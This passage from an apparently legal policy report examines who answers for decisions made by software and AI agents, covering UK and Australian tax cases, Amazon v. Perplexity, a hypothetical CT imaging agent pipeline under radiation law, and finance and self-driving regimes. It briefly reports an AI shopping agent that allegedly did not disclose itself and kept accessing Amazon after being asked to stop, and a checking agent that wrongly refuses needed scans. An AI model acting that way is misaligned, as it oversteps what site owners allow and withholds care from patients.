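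English courts have not settled whether a decision made by software can count as the minister's own, as an official's can. Some of Lord Greene's reasons apply to software too. Ministers are as busy as ever, and they can answer to Parliament for a computer system just as they can for an official. But Lord Greene also assumed that ministers would give important matters to responsible and experienced officials, who would think about them. The best evidence of how the courts might approach the question comes from disputes over late tax returns.

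### Tax notices that no official wrote

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), automates much of its correspondence under statutes that refer to "an officer". Khan Properties received a penalty for filing its company tax return on 16 May 2017, when it was due on 31 March. Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017) reports that the notice came from "HMRC CT Services" and named nobody, although it contained the words "I attach". The company appealed, arguing that HMRC's sudden withdrawal of its filing software had delayed the company's accountant. In the First-tier Tribunal, Judge Richard Thomas also considered who had imposed the penalty.

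Section 100(1) of the Taxes Management Act 1970 allows an authorised officer to impose a penalty and set it at the amount that "in his opinion, is correct or appropriate". The tribunal in *Khan Properties v HMRC* held that only a flesh and blood human being can do this, according to Ross Martin's *Computer not permitted to issue penalties*. The penalty in that case was invalid because a computer had issued it. The tribunal's reading is natural, since the statute refers to the officer's opinion.

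The Court of Appeal had considered a closely related question a year earlier in *Donaldson*. It accepted that HMRC could decide, as a general policy, to penalise everyone whose return was more than three months late. But according to Mazars' *Company tax return late filing penalty must be issued by an individual* (2017), it had "considerable doubts" about whether a computer programmed to apply the policy could give the required notice, and it left the point undecided.

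Judge Thomas confined the ruling to one kind of company penalty, but the argument came up in other cases. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Expion Silverstone Ltd v Revenue & Customs* (2018), a taxpayer escaped penalties for three periods because HMRC had no evidence that an authorised officer had decided on them. Other appeals challenged an earlier step, the notice requiring someone to file a return.

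Two of those appeals reached the Upper Tribunal in *HMRC v Rogers and Shaw* (2019). Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw had received penalties for filing their 2015–16 returns late. Section 8 of the 1970 Act requires a notice to file to come from "an officer of the Board". The First-tier Tribunal had cancelled the penalties because no named officer had given one. HMRC's standard notice had no signature and used "we" throughout.

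The Upper Tribunal disagreed. It held that section 8 requires an officer's authority and doesn't require the notice to identify the officer. A police constable could not validly demand a tax return, but any HMRC officer could, named or not. The tribunal then examined how HMRC actually produced the notices, using unchallenged statements from four of its officers:

1. A team of officers writes the criteria for who must file a return, and keeps them up to date.
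2. Computers scan HMRC's database for taxpayers who meet the criteria.
3. A small team checks a sample of 200 cases by hand.
4. HMRC sends the digital notices, and a contractor prints and posts the paper ones.

The tribunal held that this was enough, because officers had decided the criteria and it made no difference that a computer had found the people who met them. It observed that the legislation "does not require officers personally to place stamped letters in post-boxes".

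*Rogers and Shaw* and *Khan* can be reconciled because they concern different statutory requirements. Section 8 requires somebody to give a notice, and a rule written in advance can determine who receives one. Section 100 requires an opinion about the right penalty. An officer might hold such an opinion about a whole class of late returns, but HMRC would have to show that an officer actually did. The Upper Tribunal noted how narrowly Judge Thomas had confined *Khan* and did not overrule it.

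The process the tribunal accepted resembles the one in which a consultant radiologist writes guidelines and an operator authorises scans under them. In radiology, though, a human compares each request with the guidelines and may notice something odd. HMRC's officers checked 200 cases, and only to see whether the computer had applied the criteria correctly. Rogers told the First-tier Tribunal that he had telephoned in early 2015 to say he had retired, and that HMRC had no log of the call. If so, neither HMRC's computer nor an officer working from the same database could have taken the call into account, but an officer could have telephoned Rogers.

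### A letter that nobody decided to send

The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows that a person who relies on an official letter can lose when a court requires a human mind behind a decision. The taxpayer owed a large sum in tax and interest. After discussions with the tax office, he received a letter saying it would accept about A$839,000, including interest, by the end of January 2015. He borrowed the money and paid. The office later demanded more than A$300,000 in interest, saying it had never decided to cancel any.

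An official had typed some details into a computer system, which produced the letter from a template. The official had not read the letter before it went out and had not meant to cancel the interest. Two of the three Federal Court judges held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was only an outward expression, so the taxpayer had no decision to rely on. The High Court refused him permission to appeal.

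Justice Kerr dissented, writing that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static", because machines now make some decisions without any human mental process. He also considered it unfair for an agency to send a letter that any reader would take for a decision and then disown it because of what an official had or had not thought, which recipients have no way to check.

The majority's test in *Pintarich* is much like the one in *Khan*, but it hurt the Australian taxpayer, whereas the test in *Khan* helped the British one. Under *Khan*, an agency that leaves humans out can't enforce its penalty, while under *Pintarich* it can escape its own promise for the same reason. The dissent puts the risk of a bad template on the agency, which is better placed to bear it because it designs the process and knows whether anyone read the letter. The majority's test does preserve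 the ordinary meaning of "decision", though, and it would prevent a stray template from waiving public money without an official's agreement.

A trust that used an AI agent to write to patients could be in either position. If the agent told a patient that a consultant had decided no follow-up was needed, a court following *Pintarich* might well find that no consultant had made that decision. The finding would be accurate, but it would do little to help a patient who had stayed at home because of the letter.

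### Laws that attribute a computer's decision to an official

Legislatures can avoid these disputes by passing a law that treats a computer's act as the official's. HMRC announced such a law on 31 October 2019, shortly before the hearing in *Rogers and Shaw*. In its *Automation technical note* (2019), HMRC promised that "nothing will change for taxpayers". Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 provides that HMRC may do anything an officer could do under a tax enactment, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", and with the same effect. The section also applies retrospectively, except to taxpayers who had already won on the point. Notices kept arriving as before, but other taxpayers could no longer rely on the argument that had succeeded in *Khan*.

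After *Rogers and Shaw*, HMRC had to be able to show that officers had authorised the criteria. In *Marano v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2023), reported in Simon's Tax Cases, the Upper Tribunal ruled that section 103 made such evidence unnecessary. HMRC need only prove that the notice was its own. Four officers explained the human part of the process in *Rogers and Shaw* because the law then made it relevant. They would not need to do so in a similar case today.

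Other attribution laws are older. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 allows a benefits decision that belongs to the Secretary of State to be made "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Australia's Migration Act 1958 goes further, with section 495A letting the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions that count as the minister's own. Section 495B lets the minister replace some of them with decisions more favourable to the applicant.

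These provisions are useful because they make automated decisions valid and identify whom the citizen can appeal against. They also stop an agency from arguing, as the Australian tax office did, that no decision was made, at least when the program did make one. The letter to Pintarich might have fallen outside even a broad provision, because the software only filled in a template.

Where the law requires an opinion, as section 100 does, attributing the computer's output to an officer means that nobody has to form one about the individual case. That may be tolerable for late tax returns, since lateness is easy to establish and the taxpayer can appeal. Of the three provisions, the British benefits one comes nearest to creating a duty-holder because it keeps an officer responsible for the computer, but being responsible for its operation is different from considering a person's claim.

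Parliament could add a similar clause to the radiation regulations, letting a trust use a computer to do anything an operator may do. Software could then lawfully report a scan by itself. The trust would be answerable for the report, but possibly no human would have looked at the images.

### The customer or the supplier

No statute names an official when a shopper sends an AI agent to a website, so a court has to work out who acted. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit did this in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it unlawful to access a computer without authorisation, and won a temporary ban in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026), Amazon's two main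 complaints were that Perplexity did not disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and that it refused to stop when asked.

Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the same appeal court held in that case that a website can shut out another company even if users have voluntarily given that company their passwords.

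On 4 August 2026 the appeal court lifted the ban. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the main steps of its reasoning. The Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which covers individuals and companies. The assistant is neither, because however advanced it may be, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore had to decide whether Perplexity or its customer had accessed Amazon, and it chose the customer, who had used their own computer. *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) reports that Perplexity's servers had never contacted Amazon's directly, which helped to distinguish the earlier case.

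The court also relied on the rule that judges should read unclear criminal statutes narrowly, because it worried that Amazon's theory would expose ordinary users to prosecution. Yet under the court's own reasoning, the user is the one who accesses the site. Eric Goldman, the law professor who hosts McCarthy's article, asks what that means for users if Perplexity is not liable. The court noted only that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

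The ruling decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under the Act and a similar California law. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what the assistant does.

On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that did not match what Perplexity's own servers showed, and that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

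The dispute about servers matters beyond shopping. If who legally "accessed" a website depends on whose machine contacts it, a supplier can change the answer by moving part of the software to another computer, and the customer would notice no difference. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what suppliers do to help their users, and to treat the supplier as the one who acted once that help passes some undefined line. A hospital's orchestrator might well run on the vendor's servers and log in to other systems from there. In that case, the hospital and the vendor could learn little from the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about which of them a court would treat as having accessed those systems.

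## An imaging pipeline tested against the four roles

The Ninth Circuit had to work out who had acted because no statute assigned the steps of an online purchase to anyone. British medical radiation law does assign the steps of a CT scan, so a trust could check the hypothetical five-agent pipeline against the regulations one agent at a time. The only human in the pipeline is the radiographer who runs the scanner. To use the pipeline, the trust would have to add other people, and the regulations determine how much of the work they would have to do themselves.

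### The pipeline, agent by agent

The drafting agent does a referrer's work, but software can't be a referrer, so a request that goes straight from the agent to the radiology department has no referrer. A referrer must supply the relevant medical data, but the regulations don't require them to find or type it personally. A ward doctor can therefore adopt the agent's draft and send it under their own name. If the agent has left out the letter about the scan two weeks ago, the doctor has failed to supply it. The doctor could argue that they took all reasonable steps, and a court would then have to decide whether it was reasonable to trust the agent's search of the record.

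The checking agent's work involves two roles, practitioner and operator, as when a radiographer authorises a scan under a consultant's written guidelines. The consultant, as practitioner, need not be present, but the radiographer must be, because regulation 11(5) requires an operator to authorise the exposure and an operator has to be a person. A radiographer who compares the request with the guidelines, using the agent's result as an aid, can lawfully authorise the scan, but the scan is not authorised if the agent's pass goes directly to the scanner.

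The agent can also refuse a request. The regulations forbid exposures that nobody has justified, but not withholding a scan that a patient needs, so if the agent wrongly turns a patient down, none of the four duty-holders has clearly broken a duty. This gap is partly filled by the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance on the regulations, under which any request outside the criteria goes to a practitioner. A trust that followed the guidance would refer the agent's refusals to a human.

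Choosing the settings is the easiest case. CT scanners have long adjusted their own X-ray output to the size of the patient. The settings agent also influences the dose, so it counts as equipment, and the radiographer who uses it is the operator. The radiographer can accept its settings if they can see and change them and are trained to know when to change them. The trust may struggle to meet its duties to test equipment and record the current version, because the model developer may replace the underlying model without telling the hospital. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that members already worry about unannounced updates, and calls on vendors to notify the clinicians who use their products.

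Interpreting the images is clinical evaluation, which is also an operator's work. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a consultation draft from 2026, accepts that a language model may write a report, but expects a radiologist to verify it and issue the final version. One reason it gives is that human readers also consider symptoms, earlier images and blood tests. That is a good reason not to rely on a program that processes only the image. It is a weaker reason not to rely on an agent that can read the whole record, though such an agent can still leave out relevant information, as the drafting agent did when it failed to mention a letter.

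No radiation role covers sending a letter or booking an appointment. One may cover deciding what the patient needs next, because since 2024 clinical evaluation has included the "outcome and implications" of an exposure. If the radiologist's report recommends another scan in three months, the follow-up agent can book it. If the report only describes a small nodule and the agent decides that the nodule needs no follow-up, the agent is arguably completing the evaluation.

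The orchestrator, which controls the order of the steps, comes closest to the employer's duty to have written procedures. The trust holds that duty as an organisation, so no individual has to judge each patient's case, but the trust must be able to write the route down. An orchestrator that creates a new route for each patient could easily depart from the written procedure.

In the table, "maps" means that a person or the trust can lawfully hold the role while the software does the work.

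| Software's work | Role | What the role-holder would have to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the order of the steps | Employer | Fix the route in written procedures | Maps |
| Drafts the request | Referrer | Adopt the request and make sure that it contains the relevant data | Maps |
| Checks the request against guidelines | Practitioner and operator | Issue the guidelines (practitioner); confirm that the request fits and authorise it (operator) | Maps only if a human makes the judgement |
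| Chooses the settings | Operator | Check the settings before scanning and change them if necessary | Maps |
| Interprets the images for a radiologist | Operator | Examine the images and take responsibility for the report | Maps only if a human makes the judgement |
| Interprets the images and issues the report alone | Operator | Nothing short of reading the images | No lawful role-holder exists |
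| Arranges follow-up | None for the letter; arguably operator for deciding what the findings imply | State in the report what the patient needs | Maps only if a human makes the judgement |

### The argument that the regime cannot map

Someone could look at the lower half of the table and conclude that role lists don't work for pipelines at all. The argument would go like this:

1. Duties under the regulations attach only to persons.
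2. Certain steps require the role-holder's own judgement.
3. In a pipeline, no person makes that judgement.
4. So at those steps somebody has breached the duty, or nobody holds it.

Duties attach only to persons, but under the Interpretation Act 1978 "person" includes companies unless the context shows otherwise, and the regulations allow "any person" to be an operator. Even so, the trust almost certainly could not entitle the software vendor as the operator for the vendor's own agent, because the training requirement and the word "individuals" in regulation 10(3) count against a company as they do against software.

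Steps differ more than the argument implies in whether they require the role-holder's own judgement. Authorisation by guidelines already lets a consultant justify a scan for a patient they never consider, and population screening similarly stretches the referrer's role. In England, the NHS invites women for a mammogram every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. A computer system selects them, mainly by age and GP registration, and no clinician first decides that an individual woman should have an X-ray.

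The regulations expressly cover health screening programmes and don't exempt them from needing a referrer. A woman can't refer herself by accepting the invitation, because a referrer must be a registered health care professional. The regulations don't specify which post is the referrer for breast or lung screening, so that depends on each employer's written procedures. For breast screening, the obvious candidate is the clinician in charge of the local service, who would then be the referrer for thousands of women they have never met. For lung screening, an employer could entitle someone closer to the patient as the referrer, namely the health professional who assesses each person's risk. The NHS invites people aged 55 to 74 who smoke or used to for this assessment, and the service offers a CT scan only to those at higher risk.

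Breast screening is only a partial precedent for a trust that wants to make a senior doctor the referrer for every request the drafting agent makes. Screening criteria are few and public, and experts weighed the benefits and harms for the whole population before the programme began. An agent that reads free-text records and works out who "needs" a CT scan isn't applying such criteria, so the doctor would be adopting a rule that nobody had written down.

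The claim about judgement holds for interpretation. Regulation 11(5) allows an operator to rely on a practitioner's guidelines when authorising an exposure, but no regulation allows the same for reading the images. Breast screening is divided the same way, with a computer selecting the women and people reading the mammograms.

In some pipelines, nobody makes the judgement. The trust can add a radiologist to make it, but then loses much of the time it hoped to save. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, 69% of radiology departments were using AI in 2024. When asked about workload, 56% of departments reported no effect and 37% reported an increase, so at most 7% reported a saving. Those figures are two years old and the tools have improved since, but they help to explain why some suppliers would like to do without the human reader.

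The conclusion that someone has breached the duty or nobody holds it covers two different situations, of which breach is the more common. If the pipeline sent an unjustified request to the scanner, the radiographer who ran the scan would be in breach of regulation 11(1), subject to the defence of having taken all reasonable steps. If the pipeline issued a report that no human had read, the trust would arguably have breached its duty to ensure that someone recorded a clinical evaluation. The clearest example of a duty that nobody holds is the wrongly refused scan.

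So the regulations can be applied to the unattended pipeline, and they prohibit it. A drawback of the prohibition is that the burden falls on the one human left in the chain, at the scanner, who may have had no way of knowing that an agent had skipped the justification.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

The prohibition matters most in practice for chest X-rays. Oxipit sells software that reports them on its own when it classifies them as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to radiologists. Oxipit's *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025) describes a panel on autonomous reporting at a British imaging conference. According to the company, the panel made clear that regulations currently permit autonomous reporting only if a hospital meets certain conditions, such as a radiologist's sign-off and a robust quality assurance process.

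Oxipit has an obvious interest in the matter, and the sign-off is harder to arrange than it sounds. A radiologist who signs has evaluated the X-ray only if they examined it first, and in that case the software wasn't working autonomously.

As a possible middle course, a radiologist could test the software, set the confidence level above which it may report alone, check samples of its work, and claim to have interpreted in advance all the X-rays it reports alone. This would resemble what a consultant does when writing guidelines for authorising scans. But the regulations provide for guidelines only at authorisation, so a court would probably infer that a person must do the evaluation each time. The consultant also chooses which facts about a patient will count, whereas the radiologist who sets a confidence level doesn't know what the software will respond to in the next image.

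The Royal College of Radiologists insists on human reporting, but its position is provisional. In January 2026 it called autonomous AI "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", but said the technology could in time play a greater role, and pointed to large British trials. It wants regulators to demand more evidence for more autonomous tasks. For the present, its consultation draft states that radiologists will keep medicolegal responsibility for interpreting images whether or not they have used AI.

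Some of the evidence comes from tests on past images. *AI as a Medical Device for autonomous reporting of chest radiographs*, by Kale, Vadera and colleagues, reports one from a large centre. Such a test can show how a program would have performed on X-rays that people have already reported, but not whether staff in a working hospital would catch its mistakes once they had stopped looking at such images.

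The Society of Radiographers, whose members run the scanners and in some cases report the images, set out its view jointly with the Royal College of Radiologists and the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine. The society's version, *The AI healthcare 'revolution' must be led by expert clinicians* (2026), calls for consistent regulation of developers, healthcare providers and professionals. The college's version, *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*, adds that AI must enhance clinical expertise and not replace it. Read strictly, that principle would exclude autonomous reporting however good the evidence became, so it is slightly at odds with the college's openness to the idea.

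The Care Quality Commission (CQC), the enforcing authority in England, takes a similar general position. CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, last updated in May 2026, lists principles that providers must follow, including that AI can "enhance, but not replace human decision making". It also acknowledges that accountability can be unclear when things go wrong. However, it covers AI in all kinds of care and doesn't discuss the radiation regulations.

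The nearest thing to a CQC position on them comes from the AI and Digital Regulations Service, which the CQC co-founded (Flockenhaus, 2024, *Reflections on building the AI and Digital Regulations Service*). Under the service's guidance, *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, only trained human operators can be responsible for clinical evaluation. The service last reviewed this guidance in January 2023, before the 2024 amendment brought interpretation software into the regulations. Nothing in the amendment suggests that the answer has changed, but a hospital considering autonomous reporting would be relying on advice older than the current regulations.

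### Skin lesions, where no radiation role applies

DERM, software made by Skin Analytics, analyses images of skin lesions and can rule out skin cancer without a doctor having to review its conclusion. In February 2025 the law firm Bevan Brittan (2025) reported that DERM had obtained a CE mark, the approval that medical devices need in the EU, in Class III, the highest-risk class.

The firm reports that DERM is 99.8% accurate in ruling out cancer, against 98.9% for dermatologists, but gives no details of the comparison. If these figures are the share of cleared patients who had no cancer, DERM would miss about 2 cancers for every 1,000 patients cleared, and dermatologists about 11. But a program can score well on this measure by clearing very few people, and the figures don't show how many healthy patients DERM sends on to a specialist.

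Photographing a mole involves no ionising radiation, so there is no referrer, practitioner or operator. The conditions on using DERM come from medical device law, which mainly binds the manufacturer, and from care providers' general duties. According to the CQC, a provider must ensure that equipment, including AI, is safe, monitor its outputs continuously, train the staff who use it and give patients appropriate information about its part in their care. It must also offer a non-digital route if needed. These duties all fall on an organisation, and none requires a named person to look at the patient's mole.

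Bevan Brittan's article argues that it would be unjust to hold individual clinicians responsible for decisions they have been removed from. It says the disputes are likely to be between patients on one side and providers and AI developers on the other. It also raises the opposite risk, that a patient might sue a hospital for failing to use software that outperforms its doctors.

The difference between the two regimes has little to do with how dangerous a mistake would be. A missed melanoma can kill a patient just as a missed lung cancer can. The Royal College of Radiologists ties interpretation to justification because an unread scan does the patient too little good. That is a good reason to require a competent interpretation of every scan, but a weaker reason to require that a human make the interpretation, since a reliable program could provide the same benefit.

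The case for a human reader therefore has to rest on something more general, such as the CQC's principle that AI may not replace human decisions. But that principle applies to every kind of care, so taken literally it would also rule out the autonomous use of DERM.

### What the National Commission recommended

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The Royal College of Radiologists wanted it to lead a national deliberation on liability that would cover fully autonomous tools. Some of the college's members thought clinicians should always bear a degree of responsibility. The college also listed proposals for manufacturers to share liability with trusts or the government, or to bear it alone when a tool works autonomously.

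The commissioners agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption, as the minutes of the National AI Commission's second meeting record. Between 77% and 88% of respondents in every group told the Commission that the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*. They disagreed about the remedy. In Patient Safety Learning's summary, some respondents wanted providers to be liable, others preferred manufacturers, and many favoured sharing liability according to each party's role.

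The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It proposed that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators share responsibility, each with distinct responsibilities. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that contracts between manufacturers and providers should set out both parties' risk controls and regulatory commitments, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The Commission also wants the Department of Health and Social Care to bring health organisations together so that patients can obtain redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard.

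Contracts would help with some of the pipeline's problems. The trust and the vendor could agree which of them must test the interpretation agent after a new model arrives, and who must tell the radiologists. But a contract can't make the vendor an operator or release a radiologist from responsibility for a report.

Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing claims. She welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a "liability sink", blamed for risks they can't realistically manage, but was disappointed that it made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law.

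The Commission was cautious about autonomy. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes staged authorisation, which it compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and gain fuller authorisation by performing safely in real use. The Commission found that public support for AI depended partly on meaningful human oversight. Its deputy chair, the GP Henrietta Hughes, said that patients want AI to support clinicians, not replace them, and that the recommendations deliver this.

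The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) promises a co-ordinated approach across the UK and suggests the changes could clarify professionals' responsibilities. The first steps mostly concern devices. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) lists draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, a consultation in 2027 on how to classify them, and immediate trials of ways to monitor them after deployment. The government will also explore staged authorisation. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has published guidance on how its indemnity schemes apply to AI.

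Staged authorisation would fall under medical device law. It could eventually give a chest X-ray program the kind of approval DERM has, allowing the manufacturer to sell it for reporting without a radiologist. A trust that used it that way would still have nobody in the operator's role, and only an amendment to the radiation regulations could change that.

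## Role lists in finance, self-driving vehicle, data protection and AI law

If Parliament amends the radiation regulations so that software can report scans alone, the drafters can borrow from several laws that list roles. British finance law places duties on individual senior managers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves a driver's duties to companies. Data protection law applies to personal data as it passes between organisations, and the EU AI Act regulates whoever develops or uses an AI system. None of these laws lets software hold a role, but they differ on whether the holder must be an individual and on what happens when a pipeline gains another agent.

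| Regime | Main roles | Individual or company | When work is passed on | Does a further AI agent create a new role-holder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK finance | Senior manager; certified employee | Individual, alongside the firm | The firm and the senior manager keep their duties | No, but a certified person must approve a combination of trading algorithms |
| UK self-driving vehicles | Authorised company; licensed operator; user-in-charge | Companies, except for the user-in-charge and nominated individuals | A timed warning returns the driving to a person | No |
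| Data protection | Controller; processor | Either, usually an organisation | Each processor binds the next by contract and stays liable for it | Only if another organisation handles the data |
| EU AI Act | Provider; deployer | Either, but overseers must be individuals | The provider and its suppliers make a written agreement | Sometimes, and it can also turn a deployer into a provider |

### Senior managers in finance

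The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, so the regime assigns each area of the business to a named person. According to *The Mills Review* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the main regulator, a firm allocates each key area to a senior manager, applies for the FCA's approval of that person, and records what they are accountable for in a Statement of Responsibilities.

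The manager must then take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in that area. Under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can act against the manager personally if it shows that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity, and that the manager did not take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. The firm is liable for the breach regardless of what the manager did.

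If a lender's complaints pipeline wrongly rejected several hundred complaints because a sub-agent misread a deadline, the FCA could easily show that the firm broke a rule and which manager was responsible for that area. The case against the manager would then depend on whether they had the pipeline tested, limited what it could do and looked at its results. If they did all of that and nobody could have foreseen the error, only the firm would be in breach, and the complaints would have been wrongly rejected even though a named manager performed their duty throughout.

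This is a lighter duty than a radiology practitioner's, since no senior manager has to consider each loan or complaint. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime has never required senior managers to do everything personally. Delegating to software therefore fits the regime fairly easily, but the named person may have little involvement in any individual decision.

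Larger firms must already give a senior manager overall responsibility for each of their activities. Pinsent Masons report the FCA's view that this covers "any use of AI" in an activity, business area or management function, so adding an agent does not create a new senior manager role. But a single pipeline that checks a borrower's identity, assesses what they can afford and answers their complaints may touch three Statements of Responsibilities, and each manager could plausibly blame another for an error at a handoff. A firm could avoid this by writing the whole pipeline into one manager's statement.

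### The FCA on AI agents

The difficult question in 2026 has been what counts as a reasonable step when an agent acts alone. Early in the year, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the committee wanted the guidance to cover the level of assurance expected from senior managers when AI causes harm.

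The Mills Review, led by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills and published on 6 July, grades AI use on five levels according to the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver authorises what the AI has prepared, while an observer monitors an AI that acts within set boundaries. The review found that the Senior Managers Regime works well at the first three levels. It becomes harder to apply with an approver, and harder still with an observer, because the firm would struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. Most of the pipelines covered in this report would be at the last two levels.

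The review's chart of the five levels says accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise" even when the human is an observer, but its text warns that the regulator may be less able to identify "a de facto responsible party". These statements are compatible if "de facto" refers to whoever had actual control, because the Statement of Responsibilities will always name someone, but that person may have controlled very little. The review expresses hope that less opaque models and better testing tools will narrow the gap, and notes that firms want clearer guidance on reasonable steps.

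The FCA's web page *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists the review's seven recommendations. One is to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the regulatory frameworks, which leaves the content of the duty to be decided later. *The Mills Review*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, describes the application of "reasonable steps" as an open question.

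On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. According to its *AI in financial services* (2026), the examples came from its supervision of firms and its AI testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that governance and accountability was one of three areas covered. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complained that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects.

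The FCA followed with guidance specifically on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on 24 November. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms must be able to show that they understand how autonomous a system is, what risks it creates, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress. They should also prepare for customers who use their own agents to deal with them. A bank would need a way to tell that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do, and should decide whether to accept the agent's payment instructions.

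Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that customers might approve every transaction or let an agent act within preset limits. It also reports that a product can become subject to regulation as it grows. For example, an app that only presents financial information needs no authorisation, but its supplier may need authorisation once the app starts arranging loans. Albu notes that a company is not exempt just because it calls itself a technology provider.

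This settles who answers for an agent bought from a supplier. It gives a senior manager only a general idea of how much checking would be enough, the question the Treasury Committee had asked.

### The person who approves a trading algorithm

One role in the regime is much closer to an individual piece of software. The Certification Regime covers staff below senior manager whose work could significantly harm the firm or its customers. The firm must certify each of them as fit and proper and renew the certificate every year, but they do not need FCA approval.

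Under the FCA's Handbook, certified staff include anyone who approves deploying a trading algorithm, materially changing one, or combining several. They also include anyone who monitors whether an algorithm still complies with the firm's obligations. A trading algorithm is a program that decides details such as when to place an order and at what price, with little or no human involvement.

Suppose a firm has one program that decides when to sell and another that splits large orders into small ones. Even if a certified employee has approved both, connecting them requires a further approval, which is sensible because two programs that behave well separately can drive a price down together. This is the only rule in the four regimes that requires an individual to approve the joining of programs, and it is the nearest existing model for making a person responsible for how a pipeline fits together.

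The rule assumes that somebody knows about the combination beforehand. An orchestrator that chooses its sub-agents as it works could easily create combinations faster than the approver can review them. Five optional agents can be combined in 31 ways, ignoring the order in which they run. The approver would have to authorise a set of combinations in advance, much as a consultant radiologist issues guidelines, and the firm would have to prevent the orchestrator from using any others.

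The role's legal basis may soon change. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), a bill introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May would remove the Certification Regime from the 2000 Act, repeal detailed requirements for Statements of Responsibilities, and provide for firms to notify the FCA of senior manager appointments without seeking approval first. The bill was still going through Parliament in July. The FCA could keep a similar requirement in its own rules, so the algorithm approver role could remain. None of the main changes would define "reasonable steps".

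### Self-driving vehicles

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by contrast, takes duties away from the human. A car passes the Act's self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally with no one controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene immediately. A system that needs a person to keep watch is therefore not self-driving, and that person is still the driver.

This is a stricter line than the FCA's scale of human roles, where an observer who monitors an autonomous system can be the last safeguard. The Act's approach avoids blaming someone for failing to catch an error after hours in which nothing went wrong. It also means that somebody else must take on the driver's duties, and the Act divides them among several role-holders:

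- An authorised self-driving entity, normally the manufacturer or the software developer, has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test.
- A licensed operator is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is in a position to drive.
- A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who could take control. While the car drives itself, this person is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but must still, for example, have insurance.
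- Nominated individuals answer for the information that the companies give the regulator. If a company gives false safety information or withholds it, the nominated individual can commit an offence as well as the company.

If a car runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence. The regulator would ask the authorised company why it happened, and could require changes, impose a fine, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company's duty continues after approval, so it is also responsible if a software update makes the car worse at recognising traffic lights.

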